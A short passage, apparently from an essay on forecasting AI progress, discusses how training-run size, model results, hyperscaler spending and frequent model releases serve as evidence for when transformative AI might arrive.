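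Smaller training runs are ambiguous too, since a lab might have found a method that needs less computation. People should therefore consider the results of the runs as well as their size before changing plans. A researcher who sees smaller runs and weaker results could reasonably move towards longer projects, while one who sees smaller runs produce better models should prepare for transformative AI sooner.

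None of the spending tests can be settled quickly. The four big hyperscalers' combined spending rose in the third quarter of 2026, so their results could not show two consecutive quarterly falls before late April 2027. The leading labs release new models every few months, so tests of those models will provide evidence sooner.
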